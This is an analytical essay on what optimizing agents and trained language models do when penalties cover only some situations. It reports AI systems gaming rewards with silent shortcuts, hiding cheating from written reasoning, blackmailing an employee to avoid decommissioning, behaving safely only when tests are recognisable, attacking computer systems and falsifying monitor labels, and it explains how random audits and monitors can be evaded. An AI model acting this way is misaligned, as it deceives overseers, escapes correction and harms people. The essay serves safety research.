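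The objection is also practical. At a dangerous bend, drivers need to slow down before they reach it. A bright yellow box slows even those who have never driven there. With a hidden camera, a driver new to the road can take the bend at full speed and get a letter weeks later, when he may not remember the trip. Marciano and colleagues found that quicker feedback helped. In their simulator, the median speed in the 50 km/h stretches was 64.2 km/h when students heard a shutter as soon as they were caught, and 71.2 km/h when they were told by email two days later. The researchers suggest sending drivers a text message. On a real road, however, regular drivers would also learn from an instant message where the camera was.

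Public trust is harder to measure. In New Zealand, Keall and colleagues found that attitudes shifted when the hidden cameras arrived but later largely returned to where they had been. There was no sign of a lasting backlash, but we can't infer much from one rural trial about how people would react to hidden cameras everywhere. The authorities can also keep camera locations secret without hiding anything else. New Zealand's drivers didn't know where the hidden cameras were, but they knew the speed limit and had been told through publicity that the cameras were in use.

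Checkpoint locations may not stay secret for long, either. In Rajasthan, the researchers expected that if news of a checkpoint spread quickly, the number of drunk drivers caught would drop sharply over the next few days, but they saw no such drop. Their model also explained the arrests much less well when they assumed that every driver instantly knew about every checkpoint. But they note that drivers there did not yet have Waze, an app in which people tell one another where the police are. Where everyone has such an app, a rotating checkpoint may be no harder to avoid than a fixed one once it has been in place for a few minutes.

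Finally, hidden protection is hard to sell. Ayres and Levitt estimate that American owners who installed Lojack received less than a tenth of its benefit to society, because most of the benefit went to neighbours whose cars thieves also left alone. Too few people therefore bought it. The publicly known version in Mexico benefited owners much more directly and reached more cars, but some of the theft moved to Fords in the next state. Despite the benefit to owners, Ford's sales didn't improve, and the company ended the programme in 2006. The Mexican distributor then offered Lojack to any car owner in every state, so thieves could no longer tell from the model or the place which cars had it.

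## What an optimizing agent does when the cost covers only some states

Car thieves in Mexico could learn from Ford's advertisements which models to avoid. An AI agent in training learns where harm is penalized from the costs it receives when it acts. If the cost function covers only some states, the agent's best policy may be to stop doing harm, to keep doing it in the uncovered states, or to move to those states to do it, and simple algebra shows which to expect.

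### The constrained problem with a coverage mask

An agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Let J_R(π) be the total reward that the policy earns on average, and J_C(π) the total cost it incurs on average. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give the standard form of the problem:

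maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the limit on the expected cost, so a single run can exceed it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also limits the expected cost.

To describe partial cost coverage, let h(s, a) be the true harm of action a in state s. Let m(s) be a mask that equals 1 in the states the cost function covers and 0 everywhere else. The measured cost is then

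c(s, a) = m(s) × h(s, a)

True harm is the measured cost plus whatever harm the agent does in uncovered states. The limit restricts only the measured part.

Many training methods turn the limit into a price, λ, for each unit of measured cost. They combine the reward and the limit in a single expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

During training, λ rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. For a given λ, the agent maximizes the sum of r − λh over covered states and r alone over uncovered ones, where r is the reward and h is the harm. Raising λ therefore increases the penalty for harm in covered states but adds no penalty in uncovered ones.

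*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example in which raising the penalty weight λ doesn't change an agent's behavior. The agent chooses once between a safe action with no reward and an unsafe action with a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, and the cost limit is zero. It relies on a learned cost model that predicts zero cost for both actions, because the training data contained no example of the unsafe event. λ is updated from the true cost, so it rises after every round, but the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action because λ is multiplied by a predicted cost of zero. With a masked cost function, the measured cost would also be zero, so the designers wouldn't see λ rise.

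### Three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes. Route A is worth 10 to it and does 1 unit of harm, which the cost function covers. Route B is worth 9 and does 2 units of harm, which the cost function does not cover. Route C is worth 6 and does no harm.

| Route | Value without a penalty | Harm | Value at a price of 5, only A covered | Value at a price of 5, all routes covered |
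|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Choice | A | | B | C |

Without a penalty, the robot takes A. With a penalty of 5 per unit of harm on A, it switches to B. True harm doubles, but measured harm falls from 1 to 0, so the penalty seems to have worked. Any penalty above 1 per unit has this effect, because the robot loses only 1 in value by switching.

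A loose limit does less damage here than a strict one. If the designers allow an average measured harm of d, between 0 and 1, the robot does best by taking A on a share d of its trips and B on the rest. True harm is then d + 2 × (1 − d), or 2 − d, so tightening the limit by 0.1 raises true harm by 0.1.

The result depends on how much the unmonitored alternative is worth. If B were worth only 5, a penalty of 5 would make the robot take C, and all the harm would stop even though nobody was monitoring B. The economic model of crime has the same condition for moving, except that it uses the burglar's cost of moving where the robot's case uses the reward lost by taking the second-best route.

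### Random audits

Designers who can't check every trip on every route could check a random quarter of them and quadruple the penalty for any harm they find. At a normal penalty of 5, the robot then has a one-in-four chance of losing 20 on a trip on A, an average of 5, and a one-in-four chance of losing 40 on a trip on B, an average of 10. These expected penalties are the same as under full coverage, so the robot takes C.

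The fourfold charge matters as well as the randomness. If the designers checked a quarter of trips but still charged 5 a unit, the expected charge would be 1.25 a unit. The robot would value A at 8.75, B at 6.5 and C at 6, and would stay on A. The audits would avoid displacement but prevent no harm. The robot will choose C only if the expected charge exceeds 4 a unit, which at this rate of checking means charging more than 16.

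The calculation assumes that the robot is risk-neutral, meaning that only averages affect its choices. An agent that solves the standard constrained problem is risk-neutral by definition, but people often aren't. The calculation also assumes that the robot can't predict the checks. If it could, it would take C on the quarter of trips with a check and A on the rest, for an average harm of 0.75.

In the "absent supervisor" test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. A short path leads over a tile that carries a penalty of 30, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the agent can see when it is. Both types of agent that the researchers trained learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. Raising the penalty to 300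 would not have changed those runs. If the agents couldn't see the supervisor, crossing the tile would carry an expected penalty of 15 in every run, and they would avoid it as long as the detour took fewer than 15 extra steps. Leike and colleagues suggest randomized inspections for this reason.

Rare audits with large penalties are harder to learn from. If designers check one trip in a thousand, a robot that makes 500 training trips on B has a 61% chance of never meeting a check, and it would then learn that B carries no penalty. Audits also work only if the auditor recognizes the harm, so they suit cases in which designers know what to look for but can't check everywhere. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes such a case, in which labelling the cost of every step is so expensive that researchers may know only that a safety monitor stopped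 a run. The method in that paper spreads the blame for the stop over the earlier steps, so it can't assign blame in a run that the monitor wrongly allowed to finish.

### When harm stays where it was

The robot moved its harm to B because it had to choose between A and B. Now suppose it makes two separate deliveries a day, and that on each it can take a short route worth 10 with 1 unit of harm or a long route worth 6 with none. The cost function covers only the morning delivery. The robot's problem splits in two:

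max (r − λh) in the morning + max r in the afternoon

The penalty appears only in the first part. At a penalty of 5, the robot takes the long route in the morning and still takes the short one in the afternoon. Total harm falls from 2 to 1, and no harm has moved to the afternoon. A perfect optimizer therefore shows localized compliance when its choices in covered states affect neither its options in uncovered states nor the value of those options.

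A shared deadline would connect the two deliveries. If the robot earns a bonus for finishing on time and the long morning route makes it late, a reckless afternoon route that wasn't worth taking before may become the best choice. Most drivers who brake for a fixed camera lose too little time for this to matter, but it is more likely to matter for an agent with a tight budget of time, energy or computing steps.

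### Effort and measured tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out a general version of this result for employees. They studied a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher paid according to pupils' scores on a test of basic skills. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

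Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on the measured task, t₂ the effort on the unmeasured one, and C(t₁, t₂) the private cost of both to the teacher. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay, because a certain amount of it is pleasant. The teacher therefore puts effort into the unmeasured task up to the point where any more would become a burden. It follows that when extra pay raises t₁ by a small amount, t₂ changes by

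−C₁₂ / C₂₂

for each unit of the increase. C₂₂, which is positive, is the rate at which the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ is the rate at which it becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of the measured task.

The effect on the unmeasured task depends on the sign of C₁₂. If it is positive, the tasks compete for the same time or energy, and effort moves away from the unmeasured task. If it is zero, the unmeasured task is unaffected. If it is negative, working on one task makes the other easier, and both improve. When the two tasks are avoiding harm in covered states and avoiding it in uncovered states, these three cases correspond to displacement, localized compliance and diffusion. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that acting differently in different states is mathematically equivalent to dividing effort among tasks, so the comparison is more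 than an analogy.

They also show, using the example of a building contractor, that it can be best not to pay for measured performance at all. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that care. If effort on both comes out of the same total, any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor neglect quality entirely, so a fixed wage is better, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. Similarly, the robot on the three routes does less harm with no penalty than with a penalty on A alone.

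This result applies only partly to software. A contractor on a fixed wage will still work carefully up to a point, out of goodwill. An agent that learns only from its reward has no such goodwill to preserve, unless earlier training gave it a tendency to avoid harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is easier to apply to an optimizing agent. A principal can encourage a task by paying for it or by making the competing activities less attractive. Designers who can't measure the harm on route B might still be able to close the route or reduce the reward for using it from 9 to below 6.

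### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. For a content-recommendation system, these attributes could include advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

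They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these attributes slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so it would not have finished optimizing.

Reaching the minimum may not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's loss has no bound. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less extra benefit relative to the resources it uses. This example assumes that the benefits and resource use of different attributes add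 up, and that raising an attribute never reaches a point where it takes almost no extra resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the final state with the state before the robot did anything. Showing displacement requires comparing a robot with a partial penalty to the same robot without one. Such results therefore don't show that a partial penalty makes things worse than no penalty, although people sometimes cite them as if they did. Suppose the designers add one missing attribute to the objective, and the robot's optimization again settles on a final state. The attributes that are still missing are at their minimum both before and after the change, so no harm has moved to them. In the example of the three routes, by contrast, harm on B could grow only because the robot had left B alone, since A had been slightly more rewarding.

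Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. If the robot can hold every attribute missing from its objective at its starting value, any gain in the objective is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals, each time listing the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. This guarantees an improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. In the route example, adding B to the cost function in a single revision would be enough, but someone would first have to notice the harm on B, which the measured cost doesn't show.

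### What full coverage can achieve

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a cost function designed to have no gaps. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt. It earns a reward for each cell that doesn't look dirty to its sensor. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, as intended, but it can also hide dirt under a rug, or pick up a piece and never deliver it. Trained on this reward alone, it hid two pieces and delivered none.

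Osei then penalized the robot for each piece it hid and each piece it was still carrying at the end. These are the only two ways to fool the sensor, so the sensor's total always equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number hidden or still being carried. With a penalty of 2 for each hidden or carried piece, the trained robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the robot was still holding one undelivered piece at the end, so it still used one of the two tricks to a small extent. Along with the penalty, Osei added demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch of training data, because the robot was unlikely to discover the whole sequence of picking up, carrying and delivering by chance. Osei used only one grid layout.

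If the penalty had covered only the rug, the robot could have avoided it by holding dirt. But it can hold only one piece at a time, so it could have kept at most one of the four pieces off the rug this way. The amount of harm displaced depends on how much the alternative can absorb as well as on how heavily it is penalized.

Even with full coverage, a limit on average harm can leave some states badly protected. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, give an example with two equally common situations and a 5% limit on violations of safety rules. A risky plan earns 1.0 but violates a rule 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and never violates a rule in the first situation, but does so 10% of the time in the second. Standing down earns 0.3 and is always safe. If the limit applies to the average across both situations,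 the cautious plan is best in each, and all the violations occur in the second situation, at twice the permitted rate.

The same problem appeared in a wargame simulator with five scenarios. A method that limited average violations could meet its budget and still break the rules almost four times as often as allowed in one scenario. In the simple example, the risky plan would have caused even more violations in both situations, so this concentration of harm isn't in itself displacement. But designers who look only at the average could wrongly conclude that the method is safe in every situation.

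### How agents differ from offenders and drivers

In crime and speeding, harm moved less often than a simple model of rational offenders would suggest. Several of the reasons for this don't apply to an AI agent, or apply differently.

Moving is hard for many offenders, such as burglars on foot or drug dealers with rivals on the next corner. An agent loses only what its reward function deducts, such as a point per step in the gridworld. In software, two ways of causing the same harm may differ by only a few steps, so an agent can easily switch to the one the penalty doesn't cover. However, designers can increase the penalty for moving by changing the reward function, an option police don't have with burglars.

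Many offenders also search very little, whereas an agent in training tries many alternatives and keeps whatever scores best. Even a small gap in coverage can then matter a great deal. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems that generate N candidate answers, discard those that a learned safety check rejects, and return the remaining one with the highest score. Suppose that each candidate has a chance ε of being unsafe, passing the check and outscoring every possible safe answer. The chance that the system returns an unsafe answer is then at least

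1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε at 1%, this is 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500. The check may be very accurate on average, but the search picks out its rare mistakes, though only if the unsafe answers that slip through tend to score highest. If safe answers score just as well, generating more candidates doesn't make an unsafe choice nearly certain.

An agent that searches for the lowest cost can also miss some of the cost when the cost function covers every state. Agents usually work with estimates of future cost, and those estimates contain errors. If ten actions all have a true cost of 5 and the estimates are off by up to 1 in either direction, the lowest estimate will probably be close to 4, and the agent will pick the action with that estimate. Gao and colleagues found that two standard training methods consistently underestimated costs in this way, so that dangerous states looked "deceptively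 safe".

But an agent's search has limits too. Osei's robot learned by itself to hide dirt under the rug, because that takes a single action, but it needed demonstrations to find the bin. An agent that learns by trial and error will probably discover a gap one step away and may miss one that takes many unrewarded steps to reach.

Perhaps the biggest difference is the number of trials. One encounter with the police could keep a simulated driver in Rajasthan off a road for weeks, because he had so little other experience. Leike and colleagues trained each of their agents for a million steps. With that much experience, an agent can learn almost exactly which states carry a penalty, so it is unlikely to hold the false beliefs that protected unpatrolled streets.

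Fear of uncertain enforcement may explain much of the diffusion in Jersey City and on the Belgian E40. An agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to avoid a state whose recorded cost has always been zero, but designers can build in similar caution by having the agent assume the worst about costs it is unsure of. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent learns a model of the cost and a measure of the model's uncertainty, and it plans with a pessimistic version of the cost.

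A driver used to keeping to the limit may do so out of habit on roads without cameras. Modern agents may also carry behaviour over, because their neural networks tend to respond in similar ways to states that look similar. A penalty in one state can therefore change behaviour in others. If training then stops, the policy is fixed, and the agent, unlike the simulated drivers in Rajasthan, can't learn that a penalty has disappeared. It may still behave differently if it can recognize that the penalty is absent, as the gridworld agents did when they could see that there was no supervisor.

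### Whether a penalty carries over to uncovered states

An optimizer can switch to alternatives more easily than people can, searches more thoroughly and gets more trials, so it should displace more harm. But a learned penalty may also spread to states the designers never covered, which would reduce harm there too.

The second prediction has some experimental support. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants. The robot gained a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for watering a wet plant. These rewards always counted towards its true score, but it could observe them only on steps when it gave up 0.2 points to have a monitor on.

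The researchers compared three ways of handling the rewards the robot couldn't see. When they recorded an unseen reward as zero, the robot requested monitoring all the time, despite the penalty for doing so. When they left unseen rewards out of the training data, it requested monitoring only when watering. When they trained a separate model to predict the missing rewards, the robot learned to water the plants properly and stopped requesting monitoring. In other environments, where the robot could never see the reward in some states, such a model could still apply what it had learned in the monitored states.

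Treating a missing reward as zero made unmonitored watering look pointless. The same mistake with a missing penalty makes unmonitored harm appear to carry no penalty. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that a missing signal should not be treated as zero because the agent's task stays the same when a human supervisor leaves the room and the rewards stop.

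An older method avoids the problem by teaching safety without a reward signal. Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, trained an agent to predict which actions a supervisor would prefer. They report that it solved the absent-supervisor test, although their supervisor was a program that always gave perfect feedback. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) has an agent judge a state's safety by how likely the state is to be among those that safe experts visited. Neither method needs a list of every harmful state.

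The right prediction should therefore depend on what the training data contain about uncovered states. If the agent visits them in training and the data record a cost of zero, it learns from each visit that harm there carries no penalty. Similarity to covered states may slow this learning, but with enough trials the agent will learn to tell them apart, provided it can perceive some difference. If the data instead mark the cost as unknown, or the agent never visits those states in training, it has to extrapolate from the covered states, and some of the penalty can carry over. Partial cost coverage is the less favourable case because it records zeros.

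Extrapolation can also go wrong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that their robot sometimes carried rewards over to states where they didn't apply, and they proposed a more cautious method that plans for the worst of several predictions. But Bagci and colleagues point out that caution can keep a learner from finding a better plan. To show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks the rules at most 5% of the time, a learner needs at least 59 trials without a violation, and one that avoids anything uncertain may never collect them. In their example, such a learner would stand down in both situations and earn 0.3, although it could earn up to 0.55 while keeping to the limit in each situation, and no one could tell from its perfect safety record that a better plan existed.

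## What trained AI systems do when only some misbehavior is penalized

Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, can train one copy of a model with a penalty and another without it, then compare the two in situations the penalty didn't cover. This comes close to running the same city twice, once with patrols and once without, which criminologists can't do. Few published experiments use the whole design, though, and some didn't measure misbehavior in those situations before the penalty was introduced. That measurement is needed to distinguish displacement (misbehavior increased there) from localized compliance (it stayed the same there).

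Developers shape a model's behavior partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes what it does, and partly by training it to imitate examples of good answers. Both methods cover only some situations.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Models in training often find shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. A shortcut that the model discussed there was easier to penalize than the same shortcut taken without comment.

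Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common.

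The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all shortcuts, not of all tasks, so they don't show whether the model took more shortcuts in total. The 26% increase in those features is some evidence about the total. If shortcuts grew at the same rate, 100 at the start of training would have become 126 by the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model discussed | 89 | 80 |
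| Shortcuts it took silently | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this reading, silent shortcuts quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention. If open shortcuts had also fallen by 61%, the total would have dropped by nearly half, which is hard to reconcile with more signs of hacking in the solutions. Total shortcuts therefore probably rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain because the features are an indirect measure.

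This doesn't show that the penalty made the model cheat more, since shortcuts can become more common during training simply because they earn reward. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the words, but measuring its effect on the total number of shortcuts would require comparing the shortcuts themselves in the two runs. If the total would have reached 126 without the penalty, with 11.2% of them silent, there would have been 14 silent shortcuts instead of 46. The penalty would then have moved 32 shortcuts from open to silent and prevented none.

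This is displacement to another method, and it was probably easy for the model, which could take the same shortcut without writing about it. On a harder problem, a model may need to write out its steps, and leaving them out would make the problem harder to solve. That obstacle seems to be shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

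Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But leaving the reasoning unpenalized may not be enough to protect it. In the experiments in *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", or written reasoning), language models were penalized only for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated in a certain way. They also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, which was not penalized.

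This is diffusion, but the penalized behavior was admitting to the cheating, so it made the cheating harder to see. The diffusion occurred even when the suppressed information was relevant to completing the task. One possible reason is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the output, and the output tends to repeat what the reasoning contains. Leaving something out of both may be easier to learn than leaving it out of only one. The researchers used toy environments and only suspect that the same thing happens in more realistic training.

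### Safety training in chats, misbehavior with tools

Anthropic's Claude 4 models showed something closer to localized compliance. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations with a user. The company then tested them as agents, which act through tools such as email. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that the employee who is about to decommission it is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

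In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and concluded that the chat data had been good enough for models used mainly in chats but did not fully cover models acting as agents. They think that in situations the data doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

One of their tests supports this explanation but complicates it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in a scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Some of the safety training had apparently carried over to agentic tasks but was tied to the name. Misbehavior was still quite common under the name Claude, so the result is mostly localized compliance with a little diffusion.

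The researchers also considered whether training had taught the misbehavior by mistake, either through the safety data or through training in other skills. They rejected both explanations because further reinforcement learning made their test models behave better. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about training in coding or other skills, where a model might learn to pursue a goal by any means that works. If skills training did contribute, the misbehavior was not simply left over from before that training.

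A further experiment suggests that the boundary between chats and agentic tasks can be superficial. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools to chat-based training tasks that contained a harmful request, and made the accompanying instructions longer and more varied. They left the requests themselves unchanged. Behavior on the agentic tests improved slightly faster, and the difference was statistically significant. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much the tool descriptions contributed.

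Models can also learn such a boundary directly. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games", training tasks with built-in loopholes. One game contained harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models learned to behave safely in situations that resembled tests and unsafely in ones that resembled real use. Whether this is localized compliance or displacement depends on how the models behaved before training in situations that resembled real use. Because the researchers built the loophole deliberately, the game shows that models can learn the difference, but not how often they learn it in ordinary training.

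Lindsey thinks that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey bases this judgment on work with many models rather than on one experiment, but works at the company that develops Claude and has an interest in the training working.

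### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to close the gap with scenarios similar to their tests, in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They generated thousands of these scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that rejected the unethical option. They then tried better-written responses, and finally a quite different set of data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The rates below are averages over three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

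| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Cases like the test, safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, responses that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training a model on ten thousand examples of an agent refusing to do almost exactly what the test tempts it to do lowered its rate of misbehavior by only a third. This is odd if one thinks of training as a penalty on a type of situation, because the model still often took the wrong action in cases similar to its training examples. Training on responses that explained the choice worked far better, though they recommended the same action.

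Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The low rate of misbehavior on the test therefore reflected compliance only in situations like those tested.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in size and in much of their other training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

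### Training on advice

The advice data is the best evidence for diffusion. In a typical conversation, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model advises them on what to do. The model has no tools, no goal of its own and nothing at stake. Even so, training on these conversations reduced misbehavior in the agentic tests to about 1% with a twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehavior in the audits.

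The experiment shows that training on good responses about one kind of situation can change behavior in a very different kind. It doesn't quite support the conclusion that training on distant situations is better than training on close ones, because Kutasov and colleagues also wrote the two sets of data differently. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehavior was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The cases like the test apparently never went through the same rewriting, and they might have carried over better too if they had.

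Training on documents can have a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, none of them about blackmail, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit survived later reinforcement learning, although that training was again aimed at harmlessness.

None of this is strictly a penalty, since the models imitated good examples or read about them. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning "with similar effects". But while partial cost coverage records a cost of zero for the misbehavior it leaves out, examples of advice contain no information about what happens when an agent commits blackmail, so the model has to extrapolate. The Google run was closer to partial cost coverage, because the model could repeatedly take silent shortcuts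 during training and often escape the penalty.

This distinction explains several of the results, but not all. Agentic dilemmas were also missing from Claude 4's chat training, and little of that training's effect carried over to them. Leaving a situation out of training therefore seems to allow diffusion without guaranteeing it. In the experiments that penalized the final output, mentions of cheating in the reasoning were never penalized during training, yet they disappeared. Apparently, a link between the penalized and unpenalized parts of a task can spread the penalty's effect even when training includes both parts.

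Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training tasks that encourage it. A model that has learned good principles from advice could still learn from experience that a particular kind of cheating is rewarded.

### How far from the training researchers looked

Diffusion to similar cases is easier to find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten failures, one at a time, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

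An agent that tries many methods and keeps the one with the best score will tend to pick a lucky one, much as an authority that picks the worst roads will tend to pick unlucky ones. The held-out benchmark guards against this. But a method aimed at deception was still judged mainly on whether it reduced deception, so the evaluation was better suited to detecting a shift to similar misbehavior than a shift to a different kind. Anthropic notes in its summary that the researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where a model would be most likely to learn which misbehavior is still rewarded.

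Audits also have limited coverage, and some harm has occurred outside it. After investigating incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for these behaviors, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up that the model can't solve within the rules. The new tests cover a kind of harm that has already appeared and are less useful for finding new kinds.

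In July 2026, Anthropic also published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs and coached whistleblowers. These cases show that safety training leaves gaps, but they can't show displacement without a comparison with the same models before that training.

### How closely the models resemble an ideal optimizer

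An agent that perfectly maximized its reward would exploit every gap in the cost function and never give up reward in states that carried no penalty. Trained language models miss some gaps and sometimes give up reward when there is no penalty.

The model in the Google run moved only part of the way toward what an optimizer would do. At the end of training it still discussed 64% of its shortcuts, although silence would presumably have lowered its penalty. It may have needed to write about the shortcuts to work them out, or training may have stopped too soon. The models penalized for their final output changed more than an optimizer would, since they also stopped writing useful things in their reasoning, which carried no penalty. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped committing blackmail after learning to give advice, although it was never penalized for blackmail.

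In other respects the models look more like the offenders in Jersey City, who didn't know how far the operation extended. OpenAI has published extracts from models' reasoning about what someone might check. In one, a model told not to use code considers whether anyone could tell if it did, concludes that its code use would be visible, and decides to obey. In another, a model with an impossible programming task considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. A few extracts can't show how common such reasoning is, or whether it determines what a model does. But they suggest that uncertainty about what is monitored can restrain a model much as it restrains a burglar, and that a model might choose differently if it were confident that no one was watching.

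This concern with being checked can outlast training. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the research organization Apollo argues that models develop something like a concept of a grading authority and are guided by it even when nobody is training them. An ideal optimizer would do this only when it was really being graded. The habit could lead models to behave well in unmonitored situations if the grader they imagine penalizes harm, or to cause harm there if that grader rewards only finishing the task. Schoen gives an example of the harmful case, in which an OpenAI model attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without authorization.

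More reinforcement learning may make models behave more like the optimizer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tracks a model during capabilities training, using an environment where hints about what earns reward compete with direct instructions. The model increasingly followed the hints as training went on. This result comes from one artificial environment, but if the same shift happens more widely, a developer who relies on good behavior carrying over from covered situations to uncovered ones would have to recheck that it does after each round of training.
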